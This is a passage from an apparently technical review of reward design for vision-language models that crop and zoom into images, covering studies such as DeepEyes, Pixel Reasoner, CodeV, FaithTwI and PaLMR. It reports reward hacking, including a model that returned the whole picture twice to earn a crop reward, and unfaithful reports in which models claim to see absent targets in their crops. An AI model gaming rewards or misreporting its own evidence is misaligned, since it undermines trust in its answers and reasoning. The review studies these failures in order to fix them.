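During training, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 23.4 points with the tool and 15.0 without it. Most of the 8.4-point difference came from the tool no longer lowering accuracy, as it had at the start. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 without it, so the tool helped it less after training than before.

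To summarise the whole of training, Ma and colleagues added up the absolute size of each part over all the checkpoints and calculated the tool's share:

$$S_{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{\int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}{\int |A_{\mathrm{free}}(t) - A_{\mathrm{free}}(0)|\,dt + \int |G(t) - G(0)|\,dt}$$

The share of progress attributed to the tool was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The paper concludes that over 70% of the progress came from the model's own ability. But the formula ignores signs, so a shrinking benefit from the tool counts as much as a growing one. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 therefore mostly measures a decline in that benefit and overstates the tool's contribution to progress.

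They also trained both models on the same questions without a tool. Tool-free accuracy was then 0.644 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.678 for Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.636 and 0.681 after training with the tool. (The table above has 69.3% for the last figure, from a separate bootstrap analysis.) Evidently, the models' improvement at answering from the whole picture did not come from practice at zooming.

This explanation competes with the argument from presence, because Ma and colleagues did not reward the model for including a crop, yet the tool still added little. The explanation fits well with the view that outcome rewards favour crops only where they raise accuracy. As the model gets better at answering from the whole picture, crops raise accuracy on fewer questions, and more calls resemble the saturated ones in Wang and colleagues' audit. However, a small accuracy benefit doesn't prove that a model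 ignores its crops, since it may read a crop carefully and find only what it already knew.

### Gains, harms and missed calls

A small gap can also hide large effects that cancel out. Ma and colleagues therefore sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly without the tool, and then by whether it called the tool when it had one:

- *Call gain* covers questions that the model got wrong without the tool and right after a call.
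- *Schema gain* covers those that it got wrong without the tool and right when the tool was available but it made no call. (The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt.)
- *Call harm* covers those that it got right without the tool and wrong after a call.
- *Schema harm* covers those that it got right without the tool and wrong when the tool was available but it made no call.

The gap $G$ is the two gains minus the two harms. Each of these four terms is a product of three shares. If a model fails 40% of questions without the tool, calls the tool on half of those, and then gets 15% of that half right, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points.

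Training mainly made tool calls less harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer without it, its error rate fell from 39.8% at the start of training to 4.4% at the end. Qwen3-VL's fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. When the models called the tool on questions they could not answer without it, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 41.1% to 36.6%. The confidence intervals for the start and end overlap in both cases. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learn to avoid being harmed by the tool but don't master it. Adding a small bonus for correct answers that used the tool did not change this pattern.

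The success rates partly reflect a change in the questions, because those a model still fails without the tool at the end of training are harder than those it failed at the start. On a fixed set of questions that the models initially failed, success after a tool call rose substantially, but by then the models could answer many of these questions without a crop. Success improved little on the questions they still could not answer without one.

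Two of the researchers looked at why. They took questions from three of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and kept the 370 that it also failed with the tool. It had made no call on 271 of these. In a random sample of 100, the researchers thought that it should have called on 82. They labelled all 99 failures that followed a call:

| After a call | Failures |
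|---|---|
| Wrong crop | 52 |
| Crop with enough evidence, but a wrong answer | 37 |
| Right region, but still too small or unclear | 10 |

If the sample is representative, missed calls account for about 60% of the 370 failures, while the 37 cases in which the model failed to use a good crop account for 10%. These are all failures, so we can't infer from them how often the model ignores good crops overall. But the tool can help little for reasons other than unfaithful reasoning.

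### Building the zoom into the model

Training may make crops unnecessary by accident, but Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, try to do this deliberately. Their software finds regions that each contain an object and cover less than about a tenth of the picture. A large teacher model receives only the enlarged region and writes questions about details such as tiny text. Teacher models then answer each question several times, and the researchers keep the question only if the answers largely agree.

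The smaller model trains on the *whole* picture, with a box drawn around the region and a note in the question that points to it. Another small model filters out the easy questions, leaving 74,000. At test time the model has no box and no tool. The box is meant to teach the model where to look during training, so that it can later find small details without one.

Zhao and colleagues list the resulting model, ZwZ-7B, alongside others built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ZoomBench, by Wei and colleagues, is a set of 845 questions about fine details.

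| Model | Zooms at test time | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 78.5 | 67.9 | 42.5 |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5 | 73.3 | 55.6 |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 85.6 | 72.6 | 46.6 |
| Mini-o3 | Yes | 88.2 | 73.3 | 50.3 |

ZwZ-7B matches or beats both zooming models on all three benchmarks. Its large lead on ZoomBench is the weakest evidence, because Wei and colleagues built that benchmark with the same pipeline as their training data. The models also trained on different questions, so the table can't isolate the effect of not using the zoom tool. But the results show that high scores on V* Bench and HR-Bench don't require zooming.

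But training cannot recover a detail that the software lost when it shrank the picture. Chen and colleagues' VisualNeedle questions depend on roughly this kind of detail.

### Earlier training with the tool

Ma and colleagues trained two models with the same reward and questions, but the models used their crops quite differently. The researchers collected all 269 cases in which, at the end of training, a call had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether the crop had helped, and a case counted as sensible only if the human and AI judgements were both positive. By this standard, 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 cases (63.4%) and 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 (93.0%) were sensible.

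In more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's cases, the call improved the answer without a crop that both judges considered helpful. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, since their rough 95% intervals (53–74% and 89–97%) do not overlap. But the judges knew the correct answer and could read the model's reasoning, which might have made crops look more helpful than they were.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3-VL's earlier training with the tool. That is plausible, but Qwen3-VL is also a newer and stronger model, so it might choose better crops because its vision is better. The comparison is good evidence that the reward alone does not determine how a model uses its crops, but it is much weaker evidence about which other factors do.

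The outcome-reward view needs a model that sometimes reads its crops and benefits from doing so. If earlier training is responsible, it helps meet that need, since prior practice makes both more likely. But earlier training did not stop the tool's benefit from shrinking. A cleaner test would start from one model and vary only what it learns before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test while investigating another explanation, which concerns the training questions.

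### Questions that need a zoom

Zhao and colleagues suspect that models learn to ignore their crops because they can answer too many training questions without zooming. After they repeated DeepEyes's training, having the zoom tool changed the model's accuracy by only +2.2 points on V* Bench, −2.0 on HR-Bench 4K and +1.0 on HR-Bench 8K.

Their remedy is to keep choosing questions on which a good crop would help. They first used image software to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a language model to write and check 13,000 questions about them. During training, they let the current model answer each candidate question directly, once from the whole picture $I$ alone and once with the correct crops $V^+$ added. They kept a question $q$ only if the crops raised accuracy by at least a set amount $\delta$:

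$$\mathrm{acc}_t(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}_t(I, q) \geq \delta$$

The subscript $t$ matters because a question that needs a crop early in training may not need one later. Only 22.6% of the checked questions passed, even though the language model had written them to be hard. During training, the model got only the picture and the question, and had to find the right region itself.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the reward. A model that always zooms gets little practice at answering directly, so its tool-free accuracy may look lower than it should. They therefore sampled 12 rollouts per question and added a 0.2 bonus to the 0.9 reward for a correct answer if it was reached without the tool. The bonus applied only when at least six rollouts were correct and at least three of those had not used the tool. Before reinforcement learning, they warm-started the model on 1,000 examples, some of which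 showed a zoom that missed, followed by text identifying the mistake and a second, correct zoom.

The finished model, FaithTwI, scored 90.1% on V* Bench. On HR-Bench 8K it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. A version trained on the same kind of questions without a tool scored 70.6%, so training with the tool barely changed tool-free accuracy, as Ma and colleagues also found. Here, however, using the tool added almost six points, which suggests that the choice of questions and the warm start can keep cropping useful.

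### How models respond to right and wrong crops

FaithTwI also read its crops much better than earlier models did. Zhao and colleagues ran their crop-swapping test on it too, and used grey and black images as well as random regions. Human annotators separately labelled what the models did after a crop of the wrong region, whether the model had chosen that region or the experimenters had. In per cent:

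| Model | Claims target, random crop | Claims target, grey image | Claims target, black image | Does not notice wrong region | Zooms again after wrong region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 5.9 |
| CodeV | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 76.2 |
| FaithTwI | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 92.4 |

Oddly, Pixel Reasoner reported the target as present more often in a blank image than in a real crop of the wrong place. CodeV looks almost as good as FaithTwI on these images, but it also reported the target as absent from most crops that contained it, so its second zoom is not evidence that it checked the first. FaithTwI made that mistake on 8.7% of such crops. It was correct on 94.5% of the crops that either contained the target or showed a random region.

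To find out which parts of the method were responsible, Zhao and colleagues trained versions with parts left out:

| Training | Denies a visible target | Claims an absent target | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| No payment for tool-free answers | 9.8 | 4.9 | 92.6 |
| No such payment and no question selection | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 |
| No warm start | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 |

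These results fit the earlier-training explanation much better than the one Zhao and colleagues set out to test. The last model still trained on questions that needed a crop, under the same reward, yet it claimed to see almost every absent target, just as DeepEyes does. Training on such questions is therefore not enough to make a model report its crops truthfully. Leaving out the selection and the bonus lowered the score by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for leaving out the warm start.

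This test may have unfairly favored the warm start, because the text after each crop in its examples described what was visible and then stated whether the target was there, which is what the test checks. A model could learn to make such statements accurately without using them to answer. But the warm start also raised accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 73.3% to 77.3%, so it probably improved more than wording. The content of the examples seems to matter more than their number, since CodeV had 333,000 warm-start examples and still misread most of its good crops.

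The third row is also hard to reconcile with the reward explanations. That model trained with only outcome and format rewards, without question selection, and still zoomed on 98.3% of questions late in training. It was right about 91.9% of the crops. The warm start may have taught it to read crops, and reinforcement learning may only have preserved the skill, but even then those rewards did not destroy it.

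The training questions could still be a cause, because even the third model trained on the new, harder ones. When Zhao and colleagues used DeepEyes's questions instead, the model almost stopped zooming within 13 steps, so it had hardly any crops to misread. Selection also raised accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.9% to 74.8% when tool-free answers earned no reward in either case.

The training-data explanation is largely compatible with the view that outcome rewards are responsible, since it explains why those rewards would have nothing to select for. It does conflict with the claim that a tool-use bonus is the main cause. FaithTwI's success doesn't show which of these two is right, because FaithTwI had no such bonus and was even rewarded for not using the tool.

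### Answers before the crop

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the first text step, written before any crop, already contained an answer. The result helps explain DeepEyes in particular. Its first step contained an answer on 88.0% of V* Bench questions, and the final answer was the same in 95.2% of those cases. For example, when asked about the colour of a cart, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green and chose that option before calling the tool.

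This strongly supports the view that DeepEyes doesn't need most of its crops, but it doesn't apply to the other models. Pixel Reasoner gave an early answer on 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%, yet both often misreported what their crops contained. FaithTwI's rate was 20.4%, close to Pixel Reasoner's, so an early answer doesn't necessarily lead to a false report.

The researchers also measured attention while the models wrote their first response to a crop. The crop received 0.7% of the attention in DeepEyes, 1.1% in CodeV, 6.0% in Pixel Reasoner and 7.7% in FaithTwI. A crop that receives little attention can still influence the reasoning, since Hou and colleagues found that CodeV's reasoning text usually changed when they replaced its crops.

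### Facts that are stated and then dropped

A model may also see the evidence correctly but fail to reason from it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) examines this in models that reason in text about pictures, without a crop tool. In one geometry problem, a model correctly wrote that two angles were 55°, then used 125° for one of them in its calculation.

To measure how common this is, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash list the visual facts needed to solve each of 788 geometry and mathematics problems whose text does not describe the figure. Gemini then judged whether each fact appeared correctly in the tested model's response and, if so, whether the solution used it without contradicting it. The second-to-last column in the table is the product of the first two.

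| Model | Facts stated correctly | Stated facts then used | All facts stated and used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41 | 26.5 |
| With VPPO training | 65.1 | 62.9 | 41 | 41.9 |
| With Faithful-MR1 training | 61.3 | 66.7 | 41 | 45.1 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 70.2 | 54.3 | 38 | 41.4 |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6 | 49.4 | 37 | 41.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B (first row) already dropped or contradicted more than a third of the facts it had stated correctly before any of the reinforcement learning under study, so the later rewards did not create this problem. VPPO, which concentrates training on words that depend on the picture, left the problem almost unchanged. Vision-SR1, which was rewarded for good descriptions of the picture, stated the most facts but used the smallest share of them.

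*Faithful-MR1* concludes that accuracy depends more on using facts than on stating them. The table only weakly supports this. VPPO raised accuracy by 15 points without changing how many facts the model used, and the untrained model used its facts better than Vision-SR1 did but was far less accurate. The Faithful-MR1 method left the share of all facts that the model both stated and used at about 41%. It raised the second column mainly because the model stated fewer facts that it didn't use.

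The method also includes a reward. It masks the important part of the picture and finds the words in the response whose probabilities change most. It then rewards correct answers in which the model attends to the picture at least about twice as strongly at those words as at others. This reward added 2.1 points to average accuracy over seven benchmarks, and a supervised stage that trained the model to attend to the relevant regions added 0.6. So a better reward may still change a habit that the model had before it was trained with rewards.

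### Weak perception

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, look for an earlier cause in how general-purpose models process pictures. Their benchmark, published in the Findings of ACL, has 3,000 pairs of pictures that differ in the colour, position or presence of an object. A model can't find such differences from general knowledge, so it has to compare the pictures. They tested 12 models.

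Lv and colleagues asked each model whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted contradictory answers. For GPT-4o, contradictions rose from 5.0% on easy pairs to 22.8% on hard ones. They infer that models fall back on language habits or guess when they can't see a difference clearly. But seven of the 12 models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, the rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%. A model that sees no difference can consistently answer "same", so this measure doesn't track weak perception well.

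Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure: the model hardly attends to the region that changed, or it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. They also found that attention to the pictures fades as the model writes. GLM-4.5V noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the real changes. That gap doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is unfaithful, because noticing a change is easier than describing it.

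Their best evidence comes from changing a model without retraining it. They increased its attention to the pictures, weakened the layers that seemed to override visual information, and favoured words that became less likely when they hid the relevant part of the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for reasoning that matched the pictures rose from 29.5% to 33.7%. The change involved no reward, so some of the problem must lie in how the model processes pictures, though most of the problem remained.

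Lv and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for blaming the reward. They argue that Liu and colleagues confuse failures of perception with failures of reasoning and overlook what happens to visual information inside the model. The first point is fair, since an answer that stays the same when the crop changes could come from either failure. But Lv and colleagues tested no crop-and-zoom models and did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can't rule out the reward as a cause.

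Weak perception and dropped evidence fit fairly easily with the reward explanations. If a model reads crops badly or fails to reason from what it reads, using them won't raise its accuracy, so an outcome reward won't reinforce their use. But these weaknesses alone cannot explain why DeepEyes's reports about its crops got worse during training.

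## What changes when only the reward is changed

Isolating the effect of the reward requires training the same model several times and changing only the reward. Comparing DeepEyes with Pixel Reasoner doesn't do this, because the rest of their training differed too. Liu and colleagues come close. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a warm start on 2,840 of Pixel Reasoner's example traces, all but 140 of which included images, and then trained copies of that model under four different rewards.

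One copy received only outcome and format rewards. Another received Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus. A third received a new reward that depends on what the crops show, and the last received a cut-down version of that reward.

### Paying for what the crop shows

The new reward favours crops that contain the answer and little else. For one rollout it is

$$r = r_{\mathrm{acc}} + r_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m$$

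The first two terms are the usual outcome and format rewards. The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone, and 0 if it can't. Computing it requires the correct answer but no hand-drawn boxes.

The minimality term $r_m$ compares the amount of returned image in this rollout with the average for its group:

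$$r_m = \frac{\bar{I}}{I}$$

Here $I$ is the number of image tokens the crops added to the model's input, and $\bar{I}$ is the group's average. Liu and colleagues cap the ratio at 2. If the average is 400 tokens, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the reward, and one of 800 tokens adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A crop that misses the object adds nothing, however small it is.

The cut-down version left out minimality, and the model learned to earn the reward simply by returning the whole picture twice. On V* Bench it averaged 2.00 calls per question, and its "crops" added up to 199% of the picture's area. GPT-4o, the judge in the final evaluation, rated these images sufficient on only 58% of the questions, although the whole picture contains the answer to all of them. So the sufficiency rating depends on what the judge can make out as well as on what is in the image.

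### The same eight rollouts

In the earlier helmet example, the model answers the question eight times and zooms in every time. Five answers are correct, and in two of them the model reads the colour from the crop. With an outcome reward alone, all five correct answers have an advantage of +0.77.

Suppose now that the judge finds the crops sufficient only in the two rollouts that used them, and that minimality is 1. Those two earn 1.5, the other three correct rollouts earn 1, and the three wrong ones earn 0. (The format reward is the same for all eight, so it drops out.) The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.612, which gives

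$$\frac{1.5 - 0.75}{0.612} = +1.22 \qquad \frac{1 - 0.75}{0.612} = +0.41 \qquad \frac{0 - 0.75}{0.612} = -1.22$$

GRPO now reinforces the two rollouts that used a good crop three times as strongly as the other correct ones.

That result depends on the model having cropped badly whenever it ignored the crop, because the judge scores the crops without any information about how the model used them. If the model had cropped the helmet perfectly in all five correct rollouts but ignored the crop in three, all five would earn 1.5. The advantages would return to +0.77 and −1.29, and the reward would no longer distinguish using the crop from ignoring it.

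The new reward also gives credit for good crops that precede wrong answers. If all eight rollouts fail on a hard question but one crop shows the helmet clearly, that rollout gets 0.5 and the rest get 0, so its advantage is +2.65. A model can therefore learn where to look before it can read what it finds. An outcome reward cannot teach this on a question that every rollout gets wrong. Pixel Reasoner's bonus gives the same advantage to a rollout that zooms into empty sky, if no other rollout zooms.

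### Crop quality under each reward

After training, GPT-4o judged the crops as it had for the older models. Relevance and sufficiency are again in per cent of the questions on which the model zoomed:

| Reward | Relevance, V* | Sufficiency, V* | Sufficiency, HR-Bench 4K | Sufficiency, HR-Bench 8K | Calls per question, V* | Total crop area, V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and format only | 20.00 | 28.82 | 35.16 | 26.87 | 1.43 | 14.9% |
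| Curiosity bonus | 3.70 | 7.94 | 27.04 | 21.44 | 0.99 | 8.4% |
| Sufficiency × minimality | 61.26 | 75.92 | 51.39 | 44.67 | 1.00 | 4.3% |
| Sufficiency without minimality | 25.65 | 58.11 | 58.63 | 53.63 | 2.00 | 199.2% |

By arithmetic, the V* sufficiency scores in the first three rows are 49 of 170 questions, 15 of 189 and 145 of 191.

As the argument from presence predicts, the crops were worst when the reward included a bonus for making them and best when it depended on their content. The gaps on V* Bench are far too large to be sampling error over questions. They are smaller on HR-Bench, where the curiosity bonus lowered the score by eight points at 4K and five at 8K.

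The first row, however, doesn't fit that argument well. The model with no tool-use bonus produced sufficient crops on fewer than a third of the questions, while DeepEyes, which had a bonus, did so on 59%. Bad crops can evidently occur without a tool-use bonus, and a bonus doesn't always lead to them.

The model in the first row still zoomed on about 170 of the 191 questions without a bonus, whereas Su and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both found that their models stopped. The warm start probably explains the difference. About 95% of its example traces contained images, and 80 rounds of reinforcement learning may not have been enough to undo its effect.

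### Is the bonus for presence responsible?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model exploited the curiosity bonus. There are several reasons to be cautious about this.

Pixel Reasoner itself was trained with the curiosity bonus, and its crops were sufficient on 41% of the V* questions, compared with 8% for the copy. The two models had the same kind of reward, but the 33-point difference between them is larger than the 21-point difference between the first two rows of the table, so the rest of the training recipe must matter a great deal. For example, the copy was given only part of Pixel Reasoner's warm-start data and was trained on DeepEyes's questions.

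It is also unclear how often the copy earned the bonus. Under Su and colleagues' settings, the bonus stops once three of the eight rollouts for a question zoom, and a model with this warm start would probably reach that threshold on most questions. The finished model zoomed on 189 of the 191 questions in V* Bench. If the settings were the same, the main remaining difference from the outcome reward was the deduction of 0.05 for every call after the first.

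That deduction could reduce sufficiency by itself, because it discourages a second look after a miss. The copy with only outcome and format rewards made 274 calls on V* Bench, and the copy with the curiosity bonus made 189. But fewer calls can't be the whole explanation, because the first copy produced 18 sufficient sets of crops per 100 calls (49 in total) and the second produced only eight per 100 (15 in total).

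The published comparison reports only one run per reward. Other researchers have found that results can vary more between runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards. The 21-point gap may well hold up in repeat runs, but nobody has checked. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the curiosity reward made the crops worse in this set-up, but weak evidence that it did so because it rewarded the presence of crops.

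### A bonus that requires a correct answer

Ma and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of a tool-use bonus. They repeated the outcome-only training of their two models, but added 0.1 to the reward for any rollout that called the tool and answered correctly. They kept the training budget and the tests the same.

With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much more often, both on questions it could answer without the tool and on questions it couldn't. As a result, its calls corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. On questions it got wrong without the tool, the success rate of its calls improved only modestly. The bonus changed little for Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

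The version of Qwen2.5-VL trained without a tool rarely called it when the researchers offered it at test time. It spoiled few correct answers because it made few calls, not because it had learned which calls to make.

Calls became slightly more successful under the bonus, whereas we would expect them to become less successful if rewarding the mere presence of a call taught a model to make useless crops. Like DeepEyes's bonus, and unlike Pixel Reasoner's, this one requires a correct answer. That difference might reconcile the two studies, but no one has compared the two kinds of bonus directly.

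Ma and colleagues measured gains and losses in accuracy, which is not the same as crop quality or faithfulness. They suggest that a better reward would credit tool calls that correct answers the model gets wrong without the tool, and penalise calls that turn right answers into wrong ones. To train with this reward, a developer would need to know how the model does on each question without the tool.

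### Do the better crops influence the answers?

Sufficiency is a property of the crops, and the new reward is based on almost exactly what the evaluation measures. During training, one model tries to answer from the crops, and in the evaluation another model does the same with a longer prompt. We should therefore expect a large improvement on that score if the training works at all.

The improvement also appears in Liu and colleagues' human labels, so it does not come only from fooling a judge. By those labels, 72% of the finished model's crops on V* Bench were sufficient, compared with 56% for DeepEyes and 44% for Pixel Reasoner. The model also did well on relevance, with 70% by the same labels, though the reward did not directly include relevance.

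Training on Pixel Reasoner's questions instead of DeepEyes's left sufficiency on V* Bench almost unchanged, at 75.1%. On HR-Bench 4K it rose from 51% to 57%, perhaps because Pixel Reasoner's data includes many high-resolution pictures. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two sets of questions, at least for where the crops are aimed.

To find out whether the answers depend on the crops, they corrupted the crops in the same three ways as for the older models. The last two columns give the numbers of changed answers that fit the published results on V* Bench, by arithmetic:

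| Corruption | Change in accuracy, points | p-value | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the wrong region | −3.66 | 0.0156 | 7 | 0 |
| Random noise | −3.14 | 0.0703 | 7 | 1 |
| Relevant object covered | −2.62 | 0.125 | 6 | 1 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, but the three differ by just one or two answers, so there is little reason to treat them differently. All three suggest a small real effect.

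On HR-Bench, crops of the wrong region did not significantly change average accuracy, which fell by 0.63 points on the 4K images and 1.66 points on the 8K images. But accuracy on single-object questions fell by about two points at each resolution, with p-values just below 0.05. On the 4K questions about several objects, accuracy rose by a point when the crops were wrong.

These effects are larger than those for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that visual information is more involved in the new model's reasoning. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak. A significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two models differ. With crops of the wrong region, the new model lost a net seven answers on V* Bench and DeepEyes lost a net two. That gap of five has a standard error of roughly 3.6 answers, so it could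 easily be chance.

The new model answered 174 of the 191 questions correctly, and its crops were sufficient on 145, so at least 174 + 145 − 191 = 128 questions had both a correct answer and a sufficient crop. Only seven correct answers changed when the crops were wrong, so at least 121 of those 128 answers stayed correct without the sufficient crop. The test holds the text fixed, which may hide some influence. Still, although the reward made the crops much better, the model can evidently answer most of these questions from the whole picture.

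Corrupting the text also had a larger effect on the new model than on DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner, lowering its accuracy on V* Bench by 17.80 points. In both the new model and Pixel Reasoner, the textual effect is about five times the visual effect. So the new model seems to depend more on its images than Pixel Reasoner does, but it also depends more on its text, by about the same factor.

The test doesn't show whether the new model writes more useful descriptions and relies on them, or is more easily led by a false statement in its own reasoning.

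Corruption tests on the comparison copies would be more informative than any of the evidence above, because those copies share a warm start with the new model. Liu and colleagues report none for the copy with outcome and format rewards or the copy with the curiosity bonus. They did test DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, but those models differ from the new model in more than the reward. We therefore know that changing the reward changed what the crops showed, but not whether it changed how much the answers depended on the crops.

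### CodeV's reward

Hou and colleagues designed CodeV's reward to solve the same problem. They think models learn to misuse tools because the reward depends mostly on the final answer, and because early attempts at hard questions often get no reward even when some steps were good.

CodeV crops by writing a short Python program, which separate software runs. Its training has two stages, a warm start and then 200 steps of a form of GRPO. For a rollout with $K$ tool calls, the reward is

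$$R = \lambda_{\mathrm{acc}}\, r_{\mathrm{acc}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{tool}}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

The tool term has a smaller weight than accuracy. The training plots also show a format reward of up to 0.3, which the formula leaves out. For visual search questions, a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, sets each $r_k$ based on the question and the returned image. It isn't given CodeV's reasoning or code. The researchers tried judging those too in early experiments, but found it unreliable and expensive.

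The judge gives a score of 1 if the image clearly shows at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. On tasks that don't require a search, the tool term stays near zero, apart from penalties for obvious misuse such as repeating a crop that does nothing.

Even an irrelevant crop scores 0.25, so the reward seems to include a small bonus for using the tool. The formula does not define the score of a rollout with no calls, but it is presumably zero. Because the reward is averaged over calls, a rollout that misses the object and then finds it scores 0.625, which is more than the 0.25 for stopping after the miss but less than the 1 for finding the object on the first attempt.

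To test the design, Hou and colleagues trained the same warm-started model under several rewards. The reasoning column averages six scores on mathematics, charts and general knowledge, and the perception column averages four benchmarks, including V* Bench:

| Training | Reasoning | Perception | V* Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 47.7 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Accuracy reward | 51.2 | 67.5 | 82.7 |
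| Accuracy and consistency rewards | 50.4 | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| Crop scores from GPT-5-nano | 52.4 | 68.7 | 84.3 |
| Crop scores from Qwen2.5-VL-32B (CodeV) | 54.2 | 69.7 | 84.8 |

The crop scores helped slightly. On V* Bench, the full reward beat the accuracy reward by 2.1 points, or four questions. On reasoning, the difference between the two judges comes almost entirely from MathVision, a mathematics benchmark where the score rose from 23.7 to 33.6. A better judge of crops does not obviously explain that gain.

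These are all accuracy scores. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the accuracy-only version's crops contained the right object. They do say that this version drifted towards reasoning only in text, as Pixel Reasoner did without its bonus. It made fewer and fewer crops, so comparing them with CodeV's would have been difficult. The crop scores may therefore have helped partly by keeping the tool in use.

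CodeV responds to the images its tools return. When Hou and colleagues replaced those images with random crops, CodeV's later tool calls changed on 44.5% of V* questions, compared with 6.3% for Pixel Reasoner and 0.5% for DeepEyes. They attribute this to the crop reward, but they did not run the test on the accuracy-only version or on the warm-started model before reinforcement learning. CodeV's warm start included many traces with a second round of tool use, and DeepEyes had no warm start, so CodeV could have learned to try again from those examples.

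Zhao and colleagues found that, for most crops that contain the target, CodeV wrote that the target was not visible. This fits the way the reward works, because the judge checks the crop but not what CodeV writes about it. If CodeV crops the glove, writes that the glove is missing, crops it again and then answers correctly, it earns the full tool reward.

### Withholding the reward for unfaithful text

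A developer can also make the outcome reward conditional on faithful reasoning. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, did this for a model that reasons about pictures in text and gets no returned images. Its reward is

$$R = S_{\mathrm{vis}} \times (0.9\, S_{\mathrm{ans}} + 0.1\, S_{\mathrm{fmt}})$$

$S_{\mathrm{ans}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ score the answer and the format. For $S_{\mathrm{vis}}$, a language model judge compares the new trace with a stored reference trace for the same question, using a list of facts about the picture, which Gemini wrote in advance. The score is 1 if the judge prefers the new trace and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose comparisons because judges that scored one trace at a time were unreliable on traces that were only partly right. The best judge agreed with people more than 88% of the time on 100 responses to geometry questions.

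Multiplying the rewards is much harsher than adding a bonus. Suppose again that five of eight rollouts are correct, but the judge prefers only two of those five, and none of the wrong ones, to the reference. The two earn 1 and the other six earn 0, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The three correct answers with poor reasoning are now discouraged as much as the wrong answers.

The comparison model started from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with ordinary GRPO on the same number of questions, about 4,700. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

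| Training | MMMU | HallusionBench | MathVerse | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 63.8 | 42.6 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.8 | 66.7 | 45.9 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| PaLMR | 59.3 | 70.9 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 73.8 |

The largest gain over ordinary GRPO was 4.2 points on HallusionBench, which tests for false descriptions of pictures, so the method seems to improve perception. But a correct answer there doesn't show that the model reached it through its written reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues also found that multiplying scores left far more contradictory traces than adding the same scores did, which suggests some caution about multiplication.

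### What the comparisons hold fixed

Developers have also tried other rewards for crops. Ma and colleagues mention methods that reward a tool call for its estimated usefulness, and one, Visual Rationale Learning, that rewards agreement with human rationales. They note that such methods mostly assess whether a call was appropriate, and that few studies separate better tool use from general improvement in the model.

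The table lists comparisons in which researchers changed the reward but kept the same starting model. The last column shows whether they altered the returned images for both versions of the model, which is necessary to learn whether the reward changed how the model uses those images.

| Study | What the reward adds | Held fixed | Compared | Altered images in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sufficiency × minimality, or the curiosity bonus | Warm-started model | Crop content, size and number | No |
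| Hou and colleagues | Score for showing a relevant object | Warm-started model | Accuracy, number of calls | No |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.1 for a correct answer with a call | Starting model, training budget | Answers corrected and spoiled | No |
| Li and colleagues | No reward unless the trace beats a reference | Starting model, number of questions | Accuracy | No returned images |
| Kancheti and colleagues | Minimum consistency and grounding | Warm-started model | Accuracy, contradictions | No returned images |
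| Zhao and colleagues (FaithTwI) | Bonus for correct answers without the tool | Warm start, question selection | Reports about swapped crops | Yes |

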